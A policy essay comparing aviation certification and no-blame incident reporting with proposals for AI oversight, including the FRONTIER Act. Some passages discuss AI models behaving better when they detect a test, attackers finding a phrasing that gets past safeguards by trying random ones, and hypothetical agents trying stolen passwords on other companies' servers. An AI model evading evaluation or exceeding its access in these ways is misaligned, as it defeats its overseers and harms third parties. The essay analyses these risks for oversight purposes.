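n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Under the statistical rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. If one trial fails, the totals rise to about 4,700 and 4.7 million.

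A failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular product. At that rate, a service used 100 million times a day would fail about 100 times a day. Testers would need 30 billion trials without a failure to show that the service would fail less than once every 100 days on average.

Testers could plausibly run this many trials of a chatbot, because many copies can run at once. At 10,000 short trials a second, 30 billion would take about 35 days. Trials of AI agents take much longer, because an agent may work on a task for hours. If testers ran 10,000 copies at a time on four-hour tasks, they would need 50 days to complete the three million trials required for a failure rate of one in a million. Testers must also recognise failures, and no team of people could read 30 billion answers. An automatic checker that missed half of the dangerous answers would double the number of trials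 required.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what people will do with the model, which is a poor assumption for deliberate misuse. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, someone who uses a simple program to try 300,000 random phrasings has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. A very low failure rate in tests may therefore give little protection against a persistent attacker.

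A worse problem arises if the model behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only then, so the tests measured real emissions, but not those of normal driving. A language model could also come to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that may look more like tests than like ordinary use. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance.

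Suppose that a share r of the trials look enough like tests to trigger good behaviour, and that the model fails at rate p in the rest. Testers then see failures at a rate of only (1 − r) × p, and the number of clean trials they need becomes

n ≈ 3 ÷ ((1 − r) × p)

If r is 90%, the testers need ten times as many trials as before, and if it is 99%, they need a hundred times as many. If every trial looks like a test, no number of trials is enough. The testers could correct for this if they knew r, but measuring r would require knowing how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

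Testers can try to make their trials more realistic or study the model's internal workings for signs that it has detected a test. They can also watch what it does after release, although by then customers are exposed to the failures. A regulator could still learn a lot from a short review. If the NSA found that a model could plan a serious cyberattack, it could act on that finding without statistics. The rule of three limits what the NSA could conclude if it found no problems.

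### Safety cases, limited uses and engines

Testing cannot prove aircraft software safe enough either, so the FAA relies partly on evidence of how carefully a company developed it. Some AI researchers have proposed a broader alternative called a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments that a developer could make, including that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop one even if the model behaved badly. The argument from incapability is the easiest to check because testers don't have to measure how often the model chooses to do something dangerous, but it gets weaker as models improve. It also depends on the model showing its full ability in tests, so hidden differences in behaviour can undermine it too.

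A regulator that accepted safety cases would not need the usual agreed certification basis, because each developer would propose its own claims and evidence. That flexibility would suit a new technology, but it would also let the developer frame the problem. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX was also a reasoned argument, but it rested on an untested assumption about pilots. An AI regulator would need staff who could find similar assumptions in a developer's argument, and it would need enough independence to reject them.

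Another option is to approve a model only for a limited use. A hospital might use it to summarise patients' records, for example, but not to prescribe drugs. Testers could then sample real records, decide how serious each kind of mistake would be and set an acceptable rate. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to products for certain high-risk uses. Makers of these products will have to assess them against the Act's requirements before selling them. Approving models by use deals well with accidents in hospitals, but not with someone who uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers, because that person won't apply for approval.

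Regulators could also treat an AI model like an aircraft engine. An engine has its own type certificate, which covers how it performs within stated limits, and the aircraft manufacturer must still show that it has installed the engine safely. Similarly, the developer would get the model approved once, and each company that built a product on it would be responsible for its own use of the model. Thousands of small companies would then not have to repeat the model's tests, which most of them would lack the access to do properly.

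But an engine does one job, so the aircraft manufacturer can work from a specification of its thrust, fuel consumption and operating temperatures. Nobody can write such a complete specification for a general-purpose model. An engine is also fairly harmless until someone attaches it to an aircraft, while a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous before anyone builds a product on it, especially if the developer has published its weights. The comparison is more useful for dividing responsibility between companies than for deciding whether the model itself is safe.

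### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

So far, aviation regulators have started with limited uses of machine learning in aircraft. In November 2025, EASA opened the first of two planned stages of consultation on AI. The consultation initially covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). EASA's earlier guidance calls these Levels 1 and 2. It left Level 3, which covers more autonomous systems, for later, and it assumes that a system has finished learning before entering service.

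The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) draws a similar line between "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. Engineers can examine a learned system as a fixed design, but they would need other methods to assure the safety of a learning system. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses and gain experience before moving to more critical ones. It also tells its staff to avoid treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

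Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that both regulators were still developing guidance in mid-2026. The rule that engineers must trace software back to written requirements is hard to apply to a trained model, because its results come from statistical relationships in the data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The regulators must therefore assess the data and the training as well as the software. The manufacturer must show how the system performs in rare weather, with failed sensors and in other conditions unlike its training data, and where it stops being reliable. Researchers are still working on the questions that retraining raises.

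These difficulties have slowed companies down, but that may have been good for safety. Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry for *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a University of California, Berkeley report. He found little evidence of a "race to the bottom", in which competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Companies had been slow to give AI safety-critical tasks.

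Frontier developers are under no such restraint and can release a general-purpose model before learning many of its uses from customers. Nothing in EASA's or the FAA's work so far would let a manufacturer certify such a model to fly an aircraft. A government that approved these models for any use would be far more permissive with AI than aviation regulators are, even if it said it was copying aviation.

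### Audits, accords and evaluators inside the companies

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to manage their own risks, with varying amounts of outside checking, instead of requiring approval. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft, but they don't need permission to release them. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power is the closest existing counterpart to an airworthiness directive, because the Commission can act on a particular fault after release and can ask for a repair instead of a ban.

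In the United States, Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would limit state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the targets of those limits, along with laws in California and New York. An audit of a company's safety plan resembles an ICAO audit more than a type approval, because the auditor checks whether the organisation does what it has promised, and a company could fully comply with a weak plan.

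California has considered using private bodies more ambitiously. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers that earned a certificate would have had some protection in lawsuits. This resembles the FAA's delegation because private experts would make the findings. But certification would have been optional, while the FAA's delegates make findings for a required certificate that only the government can issue. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The FAA goes further by approving each employee who joins a large manufacturer's delegated unit.

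On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP. Nobody can enforce it in court. An FAA official who distrusts a delegate's finding can reject it and hold up the certificate, but the accord gives no official comparable power over an AI auditor's findings.

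In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators embedded in AI laboratories and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This would reverse the usual arrangement in aviation, where the manufacturer's employees work on the government's behalf. An embedded evaluator would have less reason to fear the company's decisions about pay and layoffs, and could see how a model behaves during development instead of first seeing it in a 60-day review. But Boeing's delegated employees had legal authority, which a company's promise cannot give an evaluator. The company could also end the arrangement if the evaluator became inconvenient.

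### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put outside checking into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would apply to three groups of developers, and each group would also have the duties of the ones above it:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
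|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

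*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues that tying the duties to large investments in AI spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape. But this approach would also let a company that had spent $20 billion on a frontier model avoid the audit and the verifier if it had not sold anything yet, whereas the FAA requires testing even when an aircraft manufacturer has no customers.

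The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, although the IAIO proposal expected computation thresholds to fall as algorithms improved. A dangerous model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

The verifiers are the bill's version of delegation. A new under secretary of commerce would license them after checking their independence from the AI industry and their proposed methods. A verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

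That rule gives a verifier a strong reason to put bad news in writing, which Boeing's delegated employees failed to do about the 2012 simulator test. But the developer would still choose and hire its verifier, and a verifier known to be strict might get less work. The bill partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

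The government would also need people who could tell a good verifier from a bad one. Even the FAA, which has supervised delegates for decades, missed what Boeing knew about MCAS. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. That official would have to write rules for safety frameworks and licensing within 180 days.

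The verifier would not approve a model before release. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding, according to Trahan's office. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

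These orders resemble airworthiness directives but have a much higher threshold. The FAA can issue a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same type probably share. The secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Unlike airworthiness directives, the secretary's orders would also expire after 90 days. The July bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

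Supporters and critics both noticed that the bill would let the government see problems it could not act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, welcomed the bill's public register of developers but complained that the government could act only on large events. Fathom wanted officials to be able to make companies correct weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. That power would bring the bill much closer to aviation, where most directives deal with ordinary faults and few ground a whole fleet.

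Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The text had not appeared a week later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on the changes. The details of any power to order corrections will depend on that text. The July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also make developers disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with little human work, and would subject it to audits.

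Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, focuses on the emergency power. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. This exclusion would be hard to defend by aviation's standards, because the FAA treats a crash on a test flight as a reason to examine the design more closely.

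Neither bill had become law by the start of December. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, though any bill will need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

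## How aviation reports mistakes and investigates accidents without assigning blame

People will make mistakes with a new aircraft design once it enters service, however carefully a regulator examines it. Aviation authorities learn about many of these mistakes through reporting systems that limit punishment. When an accident happens, a separate agency looks for the causes and leaves liability to the courts. Proposals for AI oversight copy both arrangements.

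### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

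The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. But many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA employed experts on human error in aviation and could not punish pilots. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, and the FAA funded it.

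### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a chart and climbs 500 feet above the altitude the controller assigned. No other aircraft is near. She sends NASA a report that evening, with her name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.

An analyst with experience in that kind of flying reads the report and may phone her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she filed. It keeps no record of her name and removes anything else from the report that could identify her, so it can't later tell the FAA or her employer who wrote it.

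The analyst might notice that the chart shows two altitudes confusingly close together. NASA can then send an alert to the organisation that publishes the chart, but it can't order a correction. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control equipment or procedures. It may also put the edited report in a public database or its monthly newsletter, where pilots at every airline can read it.

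ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received only 8,846 in February. Just over half of the February reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and 266 came from air traffic controllers. Since 1976, NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

Reports that lead to no alert can still help researchers find patterns. NASA says such reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

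### What the pilot gets in return

Federal regulations forbid the FAA from using the pilot's report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action against her, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

The FAA might also discover the climb without her report, for example from radar records. Its Advisory Circular 00-46F covers this case. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

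- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

The pilot who misread her chart would qualify for the waiver, but a pilot who climbed without permission to save fuel would not. Pilots may file any number of reports, but they can't use the waiver again for five years after the FAA records a violation against them.

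The waiver also affects which mistakes NASA hears about. A pilot has a strong reason to file if she knows a controller noticed her error, but if nobody noticed, she gains little except the satisfaction of warning other pilots.

### Why Europe makes reporting compulsory

European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires reports from pilots in command, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff, ground handlers, and people who design, build or maintain aircraft. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) explains that they must report any listed event that could pose a significant risk, such as a structural defect or a near collision. Airlines, airports, manufacturers and other organisations must have systems for collecting these reports.

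If a baggage loader damages an aircraft door, he has 72 hours to tell his employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority or EASA, so the regulator might not hear about the damage for six days. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. European authorities collected more than 350,000 reports in 2024.

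Few people would obey such a law if their reports could be used to punish them. The regulation therefore applies just culture, the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience. An employer may not penalise the baggage loader for what he reported. A government must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only from a mandatory or voluntary report. It must also keep the loader's personal details out of its national database.

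The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone has shown a severe disregard for an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility. For example, a mechanic who fits the wrong bolt because two bolts look alike should be safe from punishment, but one who signs for an inspection he never made should not. Many cases are harder to judge, such as a tired mechanic who skips a step that everyone on his shift skips. Employers must consult their staff and then write internal rules for applying just culture. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may take a stricter view than the employer did.

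### Why mandatory and voluntary systems coexist

A mandatory system gives the regulator a wide and fairly standard set of reports, including some from people who would never have volunteered one. But it covers only the kinds of events that someone thought to list. Most reports also go through the employer, so the system is poorly suited to a mechanic whose manager has told him to falsify records.

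For this reason EASA also runs a voluntary, confidential channel where individuals can report alleged malpractice directly and, if they wish, anonymously. The United States also combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Air traffic controllers must report certain events and can also describe safety problems through the voluntary Air Traffic Safety Action Program. Many airline pilots can report to a similar programme at their own airline, as well as to NASA.

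A voluntary report can also explain why something happened. Radar may show that an aircraft climbed too high, but the pilot can say that she misread the chart.

### Who investigates an accident

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's standards for accident investigation, states that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents. Suppose the jet from the first section crashes while landing in Cairo. Egypt must investigate because the accident happened there. Ireland, where the jet is registered, and Kenya, where the airline is based, may each send an accredited representative. So may Brazil, where the jet was designed and built.

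These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. They can bring advisers, and Brazil's would probably include engineers from the manufacturer. Egypt needs these engineers because few other people know the aircraft so well. But their employer would prefer a finding that clears its design, so Egypt keeps control of the investigation and writes the report.

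The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have helped cause the accident. In the United States, that authority is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been separate from the FAA's parent department since 1975.

An investigator can criticise people and organisations without assigning blame in the legal sense. The NTSB may conclude that a regulator's decision caused a crash, but it does not decide whether anyone should pay compensation or go to prison. Courts and police hold their own inquiries. The Justice Department's case against Boeing over the 737 MAX, for example, was separate from the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash.

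Witnesses would say less if investigators handed their statements to prosecutors. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit recordings and certain other records for purposes other than the investigation. A state's designated authority can still allow disclosure if it decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. American law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, although the board can publish transcripts of relevant parts. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

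For larger aircraft, the investigators must send a preliminary report to the other states concerned within 30 days. They should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If they can't, they should issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. According to the airline trade body, more than a third of reports for 2019 to 2023 missed the 12-month target. Other airlines may keep flying with the same hazard while they wait for a report.

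Investigators can recommend a change before the final report is finished. A state that receives a recommendation under Annex 13 must answer within 90 days, saying what it has done or will do, or why it will do nothing. Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* describes an NTSB recommendation as a formal request that the receiving agency must answer, not a rule.

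There is a case for leaving binding rules to the regulator. An investigator concentrates on one accident, while the regulator must consider the cost of a change and the other risks that the same money could reduce. If the NTSB could issue binding rules, it would later have to investigate accidents that happened under its own rules. But its independence also means that a regulator can reject good advice for years.

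### What the number of reports can show

A reporting system counts reports, and the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × share of events that people report

Suppose an airline's pilots make 200 reportable mistakes in one year and report 10% of them, which gives 20 reports. The next year they make 150 mistakes and report 40%, which gives 60. Reports have tripled even though mistakes have fallen by a quarter. Nobody can calculate how often something happens from voluntary reports alone, because the share people report is unknown and changes with their trust in the system.

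Making reports mandatory reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people may not notice an event or may hide it. EASA received between 32 and 35 reports per 1,000 airport movements in each of the last four years it counted. It treats a rise in total reports as a sign of a healthier safety culture. That is often sensible, but a regulator that always assumed it could miss a real increase in danger.

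To tell the two apart, regulators need data that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as radar tracks and flight recordings. Pierobon (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Reporting* that the value of voluntary reporting depends on workplace culture and on other data that can confirm and explain the reports. In Washington, the FAA had both reports and radar data.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

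On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The Black Hawk was flying along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route that passed close to the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the river's eastern shore at 200 feet, the route's maximum altitude there, would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on that approach. The Black Hawk was above that limit, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

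Controllers at the airport relied heavily on "visual separation", in which a pilot who can see another aircraft agrees to keep clear of it. The helicopter's crew twice said they had the jet in sight, and the controller approved visual separation both times. He was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and had 12 aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before the collision. He told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone button and blocked most of the instruction. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

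Such encounters were common. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave its analysis of the earlier evidence to a congressional committee (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*):

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 18 a year |
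| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to pilots to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Radar data for Routes 1 and 4 | Helicopters and aeroplanes within 1,000 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 a month |
| The same radar data | Helicopters and aeroplanes within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| The FAA's automated risk system | Helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

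The last row adds up to more than 15,000 encounters, which Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* called near misses. That overstates the danger, because two aircraft almost a nautical mile apart may be passing each other safely. Encounters within 500 feet, which are harder to dismiss, happened about 67 times a year on just two routes, while airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls around the whole airport. The two counts cover different events, so they don't give an exact reporting rate, but anyone who relied on the pilots' reports would have badly underestimated how often aircraft came close.

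Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed on what distance between aircraft was too close. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on safety data, notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters after the accident conflicted with later ones. Price also reports that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

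### Why the warnings did not lead to action

The FAA's air traffic division had access to most of these data. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for staff to review. They classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. According to Homendy, the reviewers looked mainly at whether people had followed the rules, and less at how dangerous each event was. Two aircraft could pass very close to each other without breaking the rules, because visual separation set no minimum distance.

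The FAA had not used its radar data to track close encounters before the accident. It also could not show the NTSB that it had done the annual helicopter route reviews its own orders required.

Other organisations had even less information. PSA Airlines, which flew the jet for American, read its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in the national programme for sharing safety data, and its own system contained no reports of near misses around the airport. Helicopter crews often did not know when they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner, because helicopters without a collision-avoidance system gave them no warning. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after it learned that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms.

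The airport's controllers did understand the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing the section of Route 4 beside the airport. They made similar recommendations in later years, but the FAA did not adopt them, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused, partly because the term applied to hazards on the ground.

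The FAA's managers did not always follow its just culture policy. Controllers said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting system, and they filed 520 reports related to the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. But some staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One safety specialist would not speak to the NTSB until her retirement was final. She described events that should have led to mandatory reports but didn't, and said she was harassed when she objected to unsafe practices. After the accident, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers, a decision the NTSB found hard to reconcile with the safety culture the FAA claimed to have.

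The NTSB attributed the collision to failures at the FAA as well as errors by the crew and the controller. Its finding of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach (NTSB, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*). It then cites the agency's failure to review the routes and available data and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, largely agreed. He told a Senate subcommittee that the problem had been "a failure to translate that data into action" rather than a lack of data (Bedford, in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*).

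### What the FAA did with the recommendations

The NTSB released its preliminary report on 11 March 2025, with an urgent recommendation to ban helicopters from the dangerous section of Route 4 while certain runways were in use (NTSB (2025)). The FAA had already restricted helicopters there after the crash. Three days after the recommendation, it removed that section from its charts, which was more than the NTSB had asked for. Controllers had been requesting a similar change for more than a decade.

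The final report followed in February 2026, just over a year after the accident. It made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In March the FAA stopped controllers from using visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes around busy airports across the country, and required them to keep the aircraft apart by radar instead. According to The Air Current, the agency said it had fully addressed seven of the 33 recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027.

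On 14 September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations "unacceptable". The board uses this label when an agency disagrees, acts too slowly or offers an alternative that would not solve the problem (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not necessarily ignored those 11 recommendations. The board can also accept a response because the agency has promised to act, so the other 22 responses don't mean that the FAA had fixed 22 problems.

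The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots about nearby traffic. The jet's existing system gave only the alert "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision. According to an NTSB simulation, ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and shown them where to look. The NTSB wants the FAA to require the equipment on all aircraft that already have to broadcast their positions.

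The FAA had declined to add such requirements in 2024. After the collision, an FAA official told the NTSB's hearing that the agency supported this one, but the agency did not say in its formal response whether it would write a rule. Bedford said the FAA could act without Congress but would prefer lawmakers to direct it.

Congress had not settled the matter either. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. The House passed its own, broader bill 396 to 10 in April 2026. According to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, lawmakers were still negotiating over ADS-B In that November, when a National Academies committee reported that the FAA had not consistently used safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its corrections worked.

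## No-blame incident reporting for AI

A pilot who misreads a chart can report it to NASA and usually keep her licence. An engineer at an AI developer has no comparable place to report that an AI agent under test tried to log in to another company's server. Governments that require AI incident reports mostly require them from companies, and mostly after someone has been hurt. In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a confidential exchange modelled on NASA's system. It would also collect reports of near misses, but it would not protect reporting companies from penalties.

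### What public databases miss

Public databases already list AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) names the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database as the most prominent. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, which the databases filter before publishing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news media instead.

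These databases can record a deepfake scam that reached the newspapers, but they often lack the information an investigator would need, such as the instructions the system received and a log of its actions, because only the developer or its customer has it. Wei and Heim found that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. They contrast this with an American database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, professional organisations and the engineers themselves.

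Near misses are even harder for outsiders to collect. If an AI agent tries to break into a server and fails, no victim complains and journalists usually don't ask about it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that, for this reason, reports of such failures would be the most valuable. Other companies running similar agents could learn from the attempt, but they currently never hear of it.

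Developers also miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people will be customers who don't know where to send a report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often can't find the right channel, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't make it any faster to report it to another. Many researchers instead use social media to post ways around a model's safeguards.

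### Seven choices

Wei and Heim set out the decisions that designers of a better system would have to make. They chose nine American industries with well-established incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used earlier research to identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, then classified systems from the nine industries to see which choices tend to go together. The last column of this table applies their dimensions to NASA's system.

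| Choice | Options | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the danger had developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
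| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and edited reports |

The fourth row describes the stages of an incident. Suppose a developer leaves a working password in a file that an AI agent can read. The password is a hazard. When the developer connects the agent to the internet, the hazard becomes a situation. If the agent tries the password on another company's server and the login fails, that is a near miss. If the agent gets in and deletes the company's records, that is harm. A system that accepts only reports of harm will receive no report about the password until three stages after the hazard appeared.

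A reporting system's goal restricts most of its other design choices. A regulator that wants to punish careless companies needs names, compulsory reports and the power to act on them. A system for learning depends on people volunteering information that makes them look bad, which they won't do if they might be fined for it. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest a separate system for each.

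In the nine industries, regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while bodies without regulatory power run the systems meant for learning. Wei and Heim call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting because NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise to protect a reporter's identity. They add that a regulator may not want to hear about some problems, because many reports can make it look incompetent. The FAA neglected its own data before the Washington collision, which makes this plausible.

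A system should also reach everyone who might know something. The longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025), counts eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. It cites a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also submitted. Knowledge of AI incidents is probably at least as scattered, since one company may train a model, another build an agent with it, and a third run the agent on its customers' accounts.

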